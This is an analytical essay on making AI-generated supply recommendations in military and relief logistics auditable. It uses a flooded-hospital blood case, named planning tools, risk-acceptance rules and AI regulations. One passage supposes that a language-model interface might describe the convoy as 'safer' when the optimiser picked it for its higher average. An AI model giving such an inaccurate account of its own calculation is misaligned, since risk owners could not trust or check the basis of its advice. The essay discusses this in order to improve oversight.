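# Auditable machine recommendations in high-consequence logistics

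## What an auditable logistics recommendation is

Logistics is the work of getting supplies to the people who need them, which includes deciding what to send, how much, by which route and when. Software has long helped planners count stock and draw up timetables. Newer systems also propose decisions. For example, a planner asks how to keep a remote clinic supplied with blood, or a fuel depot above its minimum level, and the software returns a load, a vehicle, a route and a departure time.

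A *recommendation* is a course of action that software proposes and that takes effect only if a person accepts it. A *course of action* is one complete candidate plan, so sending the same load by two different routes counts as two courses of action. The *risk owner* is the person with the authority to accept the risk of the decision. The organisation's rules determine who this is, and that person answers for the result whatever the software proposed. A recommendation is *auditable* if a competent person can check its basis before or after the risk owner accepts it.

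Checking recommendations takes time and money, and many logistics decisions don't need it. A supermarket that orders too little milk loses a day's sales and orders more the next day. A decision becomes high-consequence when a mistake can kill or maim, when supplies are too scarce for a second attempt, and when the error is discovered too late to correct. These conditions make each other worse. A lost delivery of blood does the most harm where the hospital has no reserve, and if blood is also scarce elsewhere, the depot can't send another truck.

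Military supply in the Pacific is one example. Tagup, which sells planning software to the US Marine Corps, describes an area of about 100 million square miles where transport is scarce, supply lines are vulnerable to disruption and demand shifts whenever a unit moves. Food, clothing and fuel each have their own supply chains, but Federal News Network's *DoD building AI tools to predict, mitigate risks to sustainment supply chain* reports that these chains cross at certain points, where a single disruption can affect several of them at once.

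The software's main attraction is its speed. Lt. Col. James Toomey, who runs the future operations branch of US Northern Command's logistics directorate, told Federal News Network that an AI system can assess the loss of a port or a rail line and produce recommendations in seconds. A group of people working with a spreadsheet would need days or weeks. But they would know which figures they had guessed and which routes they had rejected, while someone who receives the software's plan knows this only if the system shows it.

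### Blood for a flooded hospital

In an invented case, floods have cut off a hospital that needs blood. The blood can be sent in two ways, and each load arrives either in full or not at all.

| Plan | Units carried | Chance of arriving | Expected units | Chance that nothing arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road convoy | 400 | 0.90 | 360 | 0.10 |
| Aircraft | 300 | 0.98 | 294 | 0.02 |

The system multiplies each load by its chance of arriving. That gives 400 × 0.90 = 360 units for the road and 300 × 0.98 = 294 for the aircraft, and the system recommends the road.

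The arithmetic is right, and the recommendation may be too, but the hospital cannot receive 360 units. By road it gets 400 units or none, and by air it gets 300 or none. Convoys would deliver an average of 360 units over many identical floods, but the hospital is facing only one. A risk owner who sees only "send the convoy" cannot know that the system ranked the plans by their averages, or that the convoy is five times as likely as the aircraft to deliver nothing. They also cannot tell how far the convoy's 0.90 probability of getting through could fall before the aircraft scored higher, though calculating this takes only one more line of arithmetic.

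### From stock count to decision

Several steps come before that recommendation, and different software may carry out each of them.

The work begins with *inputs*, the values that enter the system as observations, such as stock counts or reports on the state of a road. Collecting inputs is slow when records are kept in separate places. Defense One's *Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?* describes how a planner at Marine Corps Forces, Pacific, checks whether a deployed unit has what it needs. The planner must query several databases, compare supply levels with maintenance records and build a spreadsheet from the results. The command says this can take several days.

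The next step is a forecast, because a plan concerns the future and stock counts describe only the present. Gallatin AI (2026), a company that sells planning software to the US Army, says that its Navigator platform uses a unit's mission, pace of operations and past patterns to predict how much it will consume, and warns planners when scheduled resupply will fall short. In the blood case, the forecast would cover how many units of blood the hospital will use before the water drops. The 0.90 and the 0.98 are also forecasts, although they look like facts in a table.

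The software then generates plans. In the classic form, a program called an optimiser searches for the plan that does best on an *objective function*, the formula used to score plans. In the blood case, that formula is the expected number of units delivered. The search stays within *constraints*, limits that every plan must respect, such as the aircraft's maximum load. It also rests on *assumptions*, which the calculation takes as true although nobody has observed them, for example that the bridge on the convoy's route will stand until morning.

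Other systems simulate a handful of options and compare the results. Tagup gives the example of a Marine maintenance battalion in California that is adopting its platform, Manifest. When an engine or transmission fails, the Marines have to choose between repairing it themselves, sending it to an outside provider and returning it to a depot. Manifest uses past maintenance, repair and supply data to simulate the options, forecasts demand, repair time and cost, and recommends the option that "best balances" readiness, equipment availability, maintenance capacity and mission requirements. To balance a quick, expensive repair against a slow, cheap one, the system must put a dollar value on a day of readiness. Tagup does not give that value or say who sets it.

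Increasingly, software also puts the plan into words. Manifest has a conversational interface called Argus, which lets users ask questions and explore scenarios in plain language. The sentences such an interface produces are separate from the underlying calculation. A language model could describe the convoy as the safer choice when the optimiser picked it for its higher average, and a reader who saw only the sentence could not detect the error.

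Finally, the human risk owner can accept the recommendation or *override* it by rejecting or altering it. Gallatin AI says that Navigator offers planners several optimised plans, which at least lets them see that there was a choice.

Errors get harder to see as they move through these steps. Suppose the road report behind the convoy's 0.90 is a day old and the river has risen since. The optimiser still multiplies correctly and the summary still reads well, so the risk owner sees a figure of 360 with no sign that the road report is out of date.

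### What auditability is, and what it is not

A logistics recommendation is auditable if a competent person can check its basis and could find, for example, that it relied on a stale road report. This requires a lasting record of the inputs, the assumptions, the goal, the rejected alternatives, and how easily the recommendation would change. An audit may need more than one person, because a blood-bank manager who can judge whether a hospital is likely to use 400 units may not be able to judge whether a bridge will hold.

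Much recent writing on the subject concerns AI agents, programs that carry out long series of actions on their own. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in the guidance on agents that accompanies the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, define auditability for agents in much the same way: people with the proper authority must be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did, both while it runs and afterwards. They want developers to log inputs, parameters, outputs and outcomes, as well as traces of the agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. Most of that list also applies to logistics recommendations, but a recommendation waits for a person, who can still prevent harm by checking it first, whereas an agent may act before anyone checks its decision.

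*Traceability* is the narrower ability to follow a recommendation back to the data, model version, settings and people that produced it. Auditability requires it, since nobody can check a figure without knowing where it came from, but a fully traceable system can still be impractical to audit. Suppose the blood system logs every database query, the optimiser's version number, and the value of every variable at every step, in a file of two million lines. Given a month, an engineer could establish that the 0.90 came from a particular road model at 14:05. But the log would not help the risk owner, who has ten minutes, to see that the whole choice depends on that number. Bengio and colleagues also list traceable identity, auditability and legibility as separate principles.

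Explainability, the capacity to give reasons that people can understand, fails in the opposite way, because a reason can be clear without giving the reader anything to check. "The convoy is expected to deliver 66 more units than the aircraft" is clear and matches the calculation. But without the two probabilities and their sources, the risk owner can only decide whether to believe it.

A system's record of accuracy is not enough to show that its next recommendation is sound, because judging whether present conditions resemble past ones takes some knowledge of the method. Accuracy is still valuable, and a risk owner forced to choose between an accurate forecast and a well-documented bad one should take the accurate one. But suppose a supplier's forecasts of a hospital's demand have come within five per cent of actual use for two years, and the supplier keeps the method secret. If there is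 a flood tonight, nobody at the hospital can find out whether the model has been exposed to floods before or whether its two good years were both dry. The outcome of a single recommendation is also weak evidence of whether the estimate behind it was sound, since a convoy with a 0.90 chance of arriving safely usually does, and so does one with a 0.70 chance.

An auditable recommendation can also be wrong. Auditability makes the mistake findable, and someone still has to look for it.

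Trust describes the person using the system, not the system itself. A planner may trust a tool because it has a clean interface and a good reputation, or distrust it because it once sent a truck to the wrong gate. Neither attitude is evidence about the current plan. Ideally, trust would follow from checking, but it often forms without any.

### Before acceptance and afterwards

The definition covers two occasions for checking, and they call for different evidence.

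The risk owner in the blood case may have only a few minutes to decide whether to accept a plan, with other calls waiting. A useful display would show only the two plans side by side, the chance that nothing arrives, the age of the road report, the assumption about the bridge, and the fact that the system ranked the plans by expected units. Adding the other two million lines would hide the stale road report.

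An investigator who arrives a month later has time but little reliable evidence. The stock count has changed many times, the supplier may have updated the model, and the outcome has affected how the people involved remember the night. The investigator therefore needs a *decision record*, a complete stored account of the recommendation, the data as they stood at the time, the software version and settings, the alternatives, what the screen showed, and how the risk owner responded. The investigator also needs some assurance that nobody has edited the record since.

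A good record protects people as well as exposing their mistakes. A plan with a 0.90 chance of success fails one time in ten even when every figure is correct, so a failed convoy doesn't prove that the road was the wrong choice, though everyone will be inclined to say it was. Reviewers can tell a reasonable decision that turned out badly from a careless one only by checking the record.

Developers of AI agents have begun to build records for both operators and users. Bengio and colleagues describe secured internal logs, which Google has set out for the operators of its agents, and a ledger of actions, which OpenAI has proposed so that users don't have to approve every step. They treat the two as complementary. But the ledger reports actions only after the agent has taken them, which is too late for a shipment of blood.

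### Systems in use and on trial in 2026

The Joint Sustainment Decision Tool is a US Defense Department programme to give commanders AI-generated supply plans. "Sustainment" is the military word for keeping a force supplied, repaired and medically supported. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, asked companies for proposals in August 2025. The request covered munitions, bulk fuel and the vehicles that carry it, casualty evacuation, medical materiel and spare parts (Jamison, 2025, *DOD Seeks Proposals for Advanced Joint Sustainment Decision Tool*). In February 2026 the unit announced prototype contracts with Air Space Intelligence and Watchtower Labs but did not disclose their value (Defense Daily, *DIU, DoD Partners Make Awards For Proactive Logistics Decision Support Tools*). A further contract, for US Army Europe and Africa, followed in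 July. Gallatin AI (2026) says that under this contract Navigator will help keep medical supplies moving and plan casualty evacuation, and a second company's AI system will validate the plans.

Four organisations are taking part in the tests: US Indo-Pacific Command, the Defense Logistics Agency, US Army Europe and Africa, and US Northern Command. The initial period of the prototype contracts runs to March 2027. Toomey's account is the best public description of the tool in use. A deployment plan has thousands of rows, and people struggle to see where two movements will conflict in time and place. The software flags likely conflicts and suggests responses while there is still time to act. His directorate also wants a sandbox, an environment cut off from live data, where planners could test what happens if a storm closes a port.

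Whether a recommendation can be audited depends on how much of its basis the tool exposes. The request for proposals demanded "mathematically and academically verifiable algorithms" and outputs that align with the decision-maker's objectives. These demands are sensible but leave most of the problem open. Verifying an algorithm can show that it finds the best-scoring plan for the figures it receives, but not that those figures are correct. In the blood case, anyone can verify the algorithm, which is a multiplication, but doing so would not reveal that the road report it relies on is stale.

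Jamison's *ASI, Watchtower Labs Secure DIU AI Logistics Prototype Contracts* (2026) reports that the programme also sought tools for what-if analysis and for branch planning, which means preparing alternatives in case events turn out differently. These tools could help a reviewer more, because a planner who changes the state of a road and sees the recommendation change learns that it depends on that road. Air Space Intelligence's *ASI Awarded Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) Prototype OTA* (2026) likewise promises several courses of action and a view of the trade-offs between speed, risk, sustainability and mission outcomes.

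None of these accounts mentions whether a user can see the age of a stock count or the assumptions behind a plan, how the software weighs speed against risk, or whether it stores rejected plans. The features may well exist, since company announcements and trade news are poor sources for such details, and Northern Command was still giving the developers feedback "almost daily". One priority in that feedback is a tool that senior leaders without logistics training can understand at a glance, with no "25-step click path" to a simple function. This simplicity could help a reviewer if the designers select the figures that matter, but could hurt one if they leave out inconvenient figures.

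Toomey's further argument for the tool is that people who have put their "blood, sweat and tears" into a course of action want it to win, whereas the AI sets out pros and cons objectively. He is right about the planners. Software has no stake in the convoy plan, and it may well reveal a weakness that the planners would rather not discuss. But people chose the objective function and supplied the data, and those choices reflect their preferences. In the blood case, the preference for the road comes entirely from the decision to rank plans by expected units. That preference is harder to spot than a planner's attachment to his own plan, which is a reason to display the goal.

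The Marine Corps is running a separate test in the Pacific. In August 2026 Tagup announced a contract modification, which it values at $2.1 million, to extend Manifest to selected supply problems across the whole theatre. Manifest is meant to build courses of action for equipment, parts and other supplies, and to compare them by readiness, cost, operational risk and units' ability to sustain themselves. Tagup's chief executive, Jon Garrity, told Defense One that the platform holds over 4 million vendors and more than 16 million parts, and that it can connect these to individual service requests and maintenance actions, which theatre-level planners have generally not used. The command's spokesperson was more guarded, saying that it is testing how such a tool "might automate" data gathering and whether the software can produce comparable plans within hours.

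A comparison on several measures helps a reviewer more than a single ranked answer. If the blood system had shown expected units in one column and the chance of total loss in another, the risk owner would have seen the conflict at once. Manifest's definition of "operational risk" and its method of computing the figure are not public. Its core is a proprietary method that Tagup calls Generative Reinforcement Learning. Reinforcement learning generally trains software by trial and error, often in simulation, to prefer choices that score well, and it need not produce reasoning that a person could follow. ExecutiveBiz's *KBR, Tagup Partner to Advance AI-Enabled Decision Intel* describes a system that combines this method with human input, simulates large numbers of scenarios and lets staff examine trade-offs and uncertainty in conversation. Staff can therefore question the system, but the description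 does not make clear whether its answers come from the calculation itself or from a plausible account of it.

A figure is hard to use without its basis, as the company's own results show. Tagup's *U.S. Marine Corps Medical Logistics Unit Renews Contract*, released in September 2025, credits Manifest with cutting purchasing costs by 20 per cent and the amount of materiel handled by 40 per cent, with no loss of readiness. By August 2026 the figures for Marine medical logistics were 25 per cent and 30 per cent respectively. The change may have an ordinary reason, such as a longer period or a different set of units, but neither release gives the baseline, the dates or the method of measuring readiness. The earlier release also claims a 13 per cent gain in readiness for the same budget, which it says comes from simulations. All of these numbers could be accurate, but a commander deciding how far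 to rely on Manifest for medical supplies cannot check them from what Tagup has published.

PLUTO (Petroleum Logistics Utilization Tool and Optimization), already in daily use, takes a more modest approach, and its use in natural disasters is close to the flooded hospital case. The energy branch of the Defense Logistics Agency released it in October 2024 to manage military fuel. Gay (2026), in the official account *Agile adjustments*, explains how staff lay hurricane forecast tracks over a map of fuel sites to see which are at risk, then adjust inventories, move stock in advance or reroute shipments. PLUTO also uses machine learning to forecast consumption risks and optimise inventory, and those functions raise the usual questions about auditing. But in the hurricane case, much of the basis for a decision is visible on the map. A person draws the conclusion, and a colleague who disagrees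 can refer to the same map.

That helps with review before the decision, but the map creates a problem for later investigations. Gay reports that regional commanders now brief the head of the energy branch using the interactive map instead of slides. A slide is a fixed copy of what the commander saw, whereas a live map keeps changing. Unless the system saves what was on the screen, nobody can later establish which storm track the commander was looking at when the fuel moved.

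## Who accepts the risk and what the rules require

A commander who moves fuel ahead of a hurricane accepts a risk on behalf of other people. Armed forces had procedures for accepting such risks long before software could propose plans, and they now apply them to machine recommendations. These procedures determine who decides, and therefore who needs to be able to check the recommendation. Governments have since added rules for AI. Most of these cover how developers build and document a system, and few cover what the decision-maker sees.

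### Grading a risk

Under the Department of the Army's *Risk Management* (2021), soldiers grade each hazard in an operation on two scales. Severity is the harm to expect if the event happens, from negligible (first aid, little damage) to catastrophic (a death, or the failure of the mission). Probability runs from unlikely to frequent. Soldiers estimate the two separately, and the combination gives one of four levels of risk. The Department of Defense's *Deliberate Risk Assessment Worksheet* (2020), the form on which planners record the assessment, includes the full matrix:

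| Severity | Frequent | Likely | Occasional | Seldom | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Extremely high | Extremely high | High | High | Medium |
| Critical | Extremely high | High | High | Medium | Low |
| Moderate | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Negligible | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Low |

In one of the manual's practice cases, a platoon must move a refuelling point for attack helicopters to a new site by night, using four transport helicopters. The order comes at nine in the evening, and the site must be working by half past two. Only eight soldiers are free, and two of them are new and have never run a refuelling point for this type of aircraft. Nobody in the platoon knows the site, and the rotors are likely to raise enough dust there to blind the pilots.

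This example considers only the dust, and its grades are illustrative. A crash could kill a crew, so the severity is catastrophic. If the platoon leader judges a crash on landing to be "occasional", meaning neither common nor uncommon, the matrix gives high risk. The leader then adds *controls*, the army's word for measures that remove a hazard or reduce its risk, such as landing the helicopters one at a time and marking the ground with lights. If these make a crash "seldom", meaning that several things would have to go wrong at once, the danger is lower but the grade is still high. The grade falls to medium only if the controls make a crash "unlikely".

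The choice between seldom and unlikely is a matter of judgement, and it can greatly affect the risk rating. The Department of the Army describes an unlikely event as one that planners assume will not occur, though it could. Its example is containerised ammunition detonating in transport. The matrix rates this risk as medium because the event would be catastrophic but is classed as unlikely. That rating depends on the assumption that the detonation will not occur, which the form may not identify as an assumption.

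The matrix can also hide a large difference between two plans. As a rough yardstick, the Department of the Army suggests that a harmful event is "frequent" if it happens about once in 500 exposures without proper controls. In the blood case, about 50 of 500 convoys would fail to arrive, compared with about 10 of 500 flights. Both rates are well above the yardstick, and either failure can kill if the hospital has no reserve, so both plans come out as extremely high risk. An officer who went by the verbal descriptions could defend a lower grade for the aircraft. That would separate the plans, but it would also show how much the result depends on who does the grading.

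The manual tells soldiers to give experience and technical competence more weight than any set of codes, and it warns that the level of risk is not an absolute measure of danger. It has no formula for adding up hazards. A mission's overall risk is at least as high as that of its worst single hazard, and a commander may set it higher because of how several lesser hazards combine. Software that gives a mission one overall risk score needs a method for combining hazards, and a reviewer would need to know what that method is.

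### Who signs

Each commander sets a *risk tolerance*, the level of risk they are willing to accept, and tells subordinates what it is. If the available controls cannot bring a hazard within that level, the person responsible for the task must pass the decision up the chain of command. A regulation or the command's own policy, rather than the manual, sets the rank needed to accept each level of risk, and that rank can differ between theatres. The officer who approves the risk should also have the resources to carry out the controls. For example, if the control is to land one helicopter at a time, that officer should have control of the helicopters.

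Suppose the local policy in the fuel case lets a company commander approve medium risk but reserves high risk for the battalion commander. The word "unlikely" then determines which commander decides whether to approve the move.

A software error can therefore change who approves a plan as well as make the plan worse. For example, a planning tool might recommend the new site and calculate the chance of a crash from daylight landings. If that figure is too low, the platoon leader enters "unlikely", the grade drops to medium, and the company commander approves a move that should have gone to the battalion commander. The battalion commander never sees the recommendation, so careful checking at that level can't catch the error. The person filling in the form needs to see where a probability came from just as much as the person who signs it.

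The form is a partial decision record. The preparer lists each hazard, the controls, who will carry them out and how, and the risk that remains. The preparer then recommends a course of action, and the approving authority approves or disapproves it. If the risk later rises above the approved level, the Department of Defense instructs units to stop until the proper authority agrees to continue. The Department of the Army also wants units to keep the form with their after-action records. But the form has no block for the source of a probability or for rejected courses of action. Staff compare alternatives in a briefing before the commander chooses, and a careful planner could copy that comparison into the remarks block.

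For equipment, the US Defense Department uses a separate standard, MIL-STD-882E. The current version dates from September 2023 and covers software as well as hardware, according to GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). The standard's matrix works the same way, with slightly different labels. In the version published by NDIA, a US defence industry association, a catastrophic event is a serious risk if its probability is "remote" and a medium risk if it is "improbable".

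Separate department instructions then set who may accept the risk at each level. By long-standing practice, a programme manager can accept low and medium risks, a more senior official who oversees several programmes accepts serious ones, and the service's head of acquisition accepts high ones. NDIA's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), a briefing on these rules, also separates low and medium risks from serious and high ones. Since 2007 the department has required acceptance before anyone is exposed to the hazard. AcqNotes' *Element 7 Accept Risk and Document* quotes a further requirement that a representative of the system's users formally concur before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. If data from service show that a hazard is worse than previously thought, someone must also accept the revised risk.

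MIL-STD-882E also sorts software by how much control it has over a hazard, with autonomous software in the top category. Software that gives an operator safety-related information to use in a decision, as a recommendation system usually does, is generally "influential", a much lower category. Where a failure could be catastrophic, developers of autonomous software must analyse it down to the code, while developers of influential software can stop at its requirements and architecture. The lighter analysis is reasonable if the operator really checks the information, but if the operator can't, the software has more control over the outcome than its category implies.

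### Signing for a shorter distance

Ammunition storage provides a long-established example of accepting a risk in writing. The US Defense Department's explosives safety rules set minimum distances between stored ammunition and other places. For ammunition that can explode all at once, the distance to inhabited buildings grows with the cube root of the explosive weight. Up to 100,000 pounds, the basic formula is

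*D* = 40 × *W*^(1/3)

where *D* is the distance in feet and *W* the weight of explosive in pounds. A separate minimum applies for flying fragments.

Suppose a depot needs to hold 100,000 pounds and the nearest houses are 1,600 feet away. The formula requires about 1,857 feet, so the depot is about 257 feet short. At 1,600 feet, the formula permits (1,600 ÷ 40)³ = 64,000 pounds. The depot can store that smaller amount, or it can seek permission to depart from the rule, which requires an official with enough authority to sign for the risk to the people in the houses.

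The official can check nearly everything that matters, because the rule is public, the arithmetic takes a minute, and anybody can measure the distance to the houses. The document also shows that storing 64,000 pounds was possible, so the official knows how much the extra 36,000 pounds reduces safety.

An optimiser could easily lose this clarity. If its designers make the distance a constraint, it will recommend 64,000 pounds, and the commander may never learn that a signature would have allowed a larger store. If they make the distance a penalty in the objective function, it may recommend 100,000 pounds because the benefit outweighs the penalty. The software would then have proposed a departure from a safety rule without anyone seeing that it needed a signature. If the software showed which limits a plan breaks, and by how much, the decision would stay with the person entitled to make it.

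### What defence principles ask of the machine

The US Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, one of which is that AI be "traceable". Relevant personnel must have an appropriate understanding of the technology, including "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation". This goes further than tracing the origins of an output, because it also covers people's understanding. But the wording applies "auditable" to methods, sources and documents, so a supplier could satisfy it with an excellent file on how it built a road model, even if the file contained nothing about the data behind a particular figure the model produced.

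It is uncertain how much weight the principle still carries. The department's January 2026 AI strategy puts speed first and treats slow adoption as a greater danger than AI that does not behave quite as intended. Because the principle has no penalty attached, it is easy to neglect under that pressure.

NATO's 2021 AI strategy includes a principle of "explainability and traceability", under which AI applications will be "appropriately understandable and transparent", including through review methods, sources and procedures. The principle also provides for verification and validation by NATO or member states. The British principle of "understanding", published in 2022, is more useful for recommendations because it explicitly covers outputs. It requires that AI systems and their outputs be "appropriately understood by relevant individuals", and that designers build in the means of understanding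 them. JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's policy on dependable AI, puts the British principles into practice.

All three texts use the word "appropriate" or "appropriately". A word like this is probably unavoidable, since a mechanic and a general need to understand different things. But it lets each project team decide what its users need to understand, and a team that is behind schedule has a reason to decide they need to understand very little.

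A British training card shows more clearly what the principle could mean in practice. *AI-Driven Command Decisions and Battlefield Recommendations*, produced with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, describes a hypothetical case in which a commander approves a strike on a system's advice. The data on civilian movements are flawed, and civilians die. The card recommends that the system point out its uncertainties, present alternative courses of action, quantify risks and "provide a clear rationale for its recommendations". This is close to a specification for an auditable recommendation, and it would suit a fuel convoy as well as an air strike. However, the card is a prompt for discussion, and the policy itself is set out elsewhere.

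The card is less clear about blame. It calls accountability a shared responsibility between the developer and the armed forces, but also says that commanders remain "ultimately accountable". These statements are compatible if developers answer for the system's accuracy and commanders answer for the decision. However, a commander can fairly be held accountable for a decision only if the developer has made its basis visible. In *The Battle Is Won in the Decision, Not in the Data*, Shackelford and Lilly (2026), two US Army officers with logistics experience, also leave the final call and the assessment of risk with the commander. They advise treating an optimal solution as a starting point, and note that its quality depends even on the supply clerk who types in a vehicle's mileage. The article is opinion and is not binding, but it describes the risk owner's position accurately.

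CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed ways to make this responsibility routine. It recommends that commanders set the time, place and circumstances in which staff may use a decision-support system, and that units using one be certified regularly. An officer responsible for AI would record the system's flaws and users' mistakes, much as the services already record accidents. The first proposal fits existing risk management well because a commander who already sets a risk tolerance could add a limit on machine advice to the same order. The officer's record would reveal patterns across many recommendations, but it would not help with one that nobody yet knows to be wrong.

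### Civil agencies and the EU AI Act

US civil agencies follow a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, M-25-21, issued in April 2025. It applies stricter practices to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. If a federal agency planned relief shipments mainly on a system's advice, the system could easily meet that definition. The agency would then have to test the system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and provide for human oversight. The memorandum does not cover AI in national security systems.

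These duties are sensible, and training people to interpret an output presupposes that the output can be interpreted. But none of them requires showing the basis of each recommendation to the person accepting it. An agency could test a relief-planning tool thoroughly and train its staff well before using it, and the screen could still show only "send the convoy".

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has the most detailed requirements. For systems it classes as high-risk, the Act sets some requirements for the *provider*, who develops the system or puts it on the market, and others for the *deployer*, who uses it.

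Article 12 requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime, covering events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring how the system works. Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. That is long enough for an investigator who arrives a month after the flood, but the logs may be gone by the time an inquest or lawsuit begins a year later.

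Article 13 comes closer to requiring auditability. Designers must make a high-risk system transparent enough "to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The provider must also supply instructions covering the system's accuracy, limitations and the circumstances in which it may create risks. Where applicable, the instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. "Where applicable" weakens this requirement, since a provider whose system can't explain its outputs may have little to describe.

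Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human overseers who can interpret the system's output correctly, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking), and disregard, override or reverse what the system proposes. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. A logistics company does not meet this requirement if its overseer is a night-shift planner who understands that a recommendation is bad but needs a director's permission to reject it.

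These articles would give the risk owner much of what they need for an audit. They do not explicitly require the system to show rejected alternatives or how far an input could change before another plan scored higher. The blood case suggests that a deployer needs such information to interpret an output, because 360 expected units is hard to interpret without knowing that the aircraft existed. A provider could reasonably argue, however, that a deployer can interpret an output without it.

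A bigger limitation is that the Act does not govern a purely military supply planner. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". If an army lent its planning tool to a civilian flood-relief effort, the exclusion would not cover that use, because it would no longer be exclusively military. Even then, the high-risk duties would apply only if the tool fell into one of the Act's high-risk categories.

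Those categories are mainly in Annex III, and logistics as such is not among them. Two entries come close. One covers safety components in the management of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A safety component, such as a water pressure monitor, protects the infrastructure or the people around it. Software that schedules chlorine deliveries to a waterworks would probably not count as one, even though it is important to the water supply.

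The other entry covers systems that dispatch emergency first-response services or set priorities among them, including police, firefighters and medical aid. A program that decides which ambulance goes first is therefore high-risk, but one that decides which hospital gets the last 300 units of blood is probably not, unless a regulator or court read "medical aid" broadly. The same goes for software that allocates vaccines, food, generator fuel or spare parts. Delay can kill in all these cases, but the Act's list classifies systems by type of use, not by how much harm a wrong delivery would cause.

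The high-risk duties for systems listed in Annex III were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also moved the duties for AI in products under EU safety legislation, such as machinery and medical devices, to 2 August 2028. A European emergency service that buys a dispatch system today can ask for logs and interpretable outputs in the contract, but these rules do not yet require the provider to supply them.

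### The medical-software test

The closest legal statement of auditability comes from American medical law. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 defines which software that advises clinicians counts as a medical device and so falls under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Software is exempt if it meets several conditions. For instance, it must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must support a health professional's decision about a patient. The professional must also be able to "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that the maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them.

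Almost all of this applies to the flooded hospital. A competent person reviews the basis of a particular recommendation, not documents about how engineers built the system. "Independently" means that the reviewer reaches their own judgement, which takes more than a clear explanation. Congress also gave the reason for the review, which is that the person should not have to rely on the machine.

To support such a review, the FDA recommended in its 2022 guidance that makers describe the intended users and patients, the required inputs, the logic of the algorithm in plain language, and the data and studies behind it. It also recommended that the software show the clinician relevant facts about the individual case, such as missing or corrupted data. General documentation can't supply those facts. A logistics equivalent is a warning that the road report used for tonight's recommendation is a day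 old.

Under that guidance, the FDA does not exempt software used for time-critical decisions, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the recommendation. This reasoning is troubling for logistics, since the risk owner in the blood case has ten minutes. A printout of the road model would not make the recommendation reviewable in that time, though a short display of the key figures might.

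The FDA's earlier guidance favoured software that offered a clinician several options. Under the January 2026 revision, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against software for offering only one recommendation, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. That may work in medicine, where a treatment guideline can settle what is appropriate and a clinician can look it up. Logistics seldom has a guideline that rules out an option such as the aircraft, so whoever decides that only one plan is worth showing has already made much of the decision.

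The test is a condition for avoiding regulation and does not require makers to open up their software. A maker who hides the basis for its product's advice can still sell the product, but must follow the FDA's rules for devices. This bargain is attractive because either the user can check the advice or a regulator has checked the system. Military and relief logistics have no equivalent regulator, so a supplier who hides the basis often faces no other check. The test also covers only the review before a decision and does not require the maker to keep a record of what the clinician saw.

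### Where the rules leave a gap

The rules differ most in whether they provide for a log, which helps investigators, and whether they require that the risk owner be able to understand the basis for a recommendation.

| Rule | Log or record | Basis the user can understand | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Army risk form | Signed record of hazards, controls and approval | No requirement to show the source of a probability | Not written for machine advice |
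| US defence "traceable" principle | Auditable documentation, but no log of each recommendation | "Appropriate understanding" of the technology | No penalty attached |
| NATO and British defence principles | None specified | Yes, where "appropriate" | Each project decides what is appropriate |
| OMB M-25-21 | Monitoring and an impact assessment, but no log of each recommendation | Indirectly, through training and oversight | Excludes national security systems |
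| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | Yes, enough to interpret the output | Excludes military use and most logistics; not yet in application |
| US medical-software test | None | Yes, for each recommendation | Covers decisions about individual patients, as a condition of exemption |

The two strongest entries in the table are the EU's logging duty, which would help to reconstruct a recommendation, and the American medical test, which would help to judge it beforehand. No rule in the table requires both for a shipment of supplies, and for many civilian shipments the rules require neither. If a private distributor in the EU used software to send blood to the flooded hospital, the medical test would not apply, and Annex III probably would not either. The distributor would still have ordinary duties under medical and liability law, but those concern the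 blood and the harm, and do not give the person approving the convoy a right to see where the 0.90 came from.

An army making the same delivery would require a named officer to sign for a graded risk. This is an advantage because it settles in advance who must be satisfied. But the officer could sign a correctly completed form on which the convoy's chance of failure was just the number the software supplied.

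## Tracing the data behind a recommendation

An officer asked to sign for the convoy may want to know where its 0.90 chance of arriving came from. A figure's *provenance* is the record of its origin and every change made to it. Software can keep most of this record automatically, but someone has to decide before the data arrive what to collect. An investigator who finds only the number in a database a month later usually can't work out who measured it or when.

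### What to record for each input

The convoy's route crosses a bridge, and the planning system's entry for it might contain only "open" and "20". The table lists what a reviewer would need to know about that entry, with invented answers.

| Detail | Bridge entry | Mistake it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Inspection by a roads-office engineer | Treating hearsay as an inspection |
| Time observed | Six days ago, 09:00 | Taking old news for new |
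| Time received | Yesterday, 18:00 | Blaming planners for ignoring news they didn't yet have |
| Unit of measure | Load limit in tonnes | Reading the 20 as a number of vehicles |
| Transformations | Road model turned the entry into a chance of arriving | Mistaking a calculated figure for a measurement |
| Corrections | Clerk changed the limit from 200 to 20 | Accepting an unexplained change |
| Missing values | No water level at the bridge | Assuming that the river is at its normal level |
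| Author of each change | Named engineer, named clerk, model version | Having nobody to ask |

The bridge report spent five days at the roads office before the planning system received it. A system that stored only the time of arrival would make the report look a day old, and nobody could measure the delay without also knowing when the report was made. *Trustworthy Data- and ML-Ops for Intelligent Transportation Systems and Logistics* (Cinà, Scodeller and colleagues, 2026), a review of how transport companies manage data and models, lists outdated route recommendations among the effects of delayed information.

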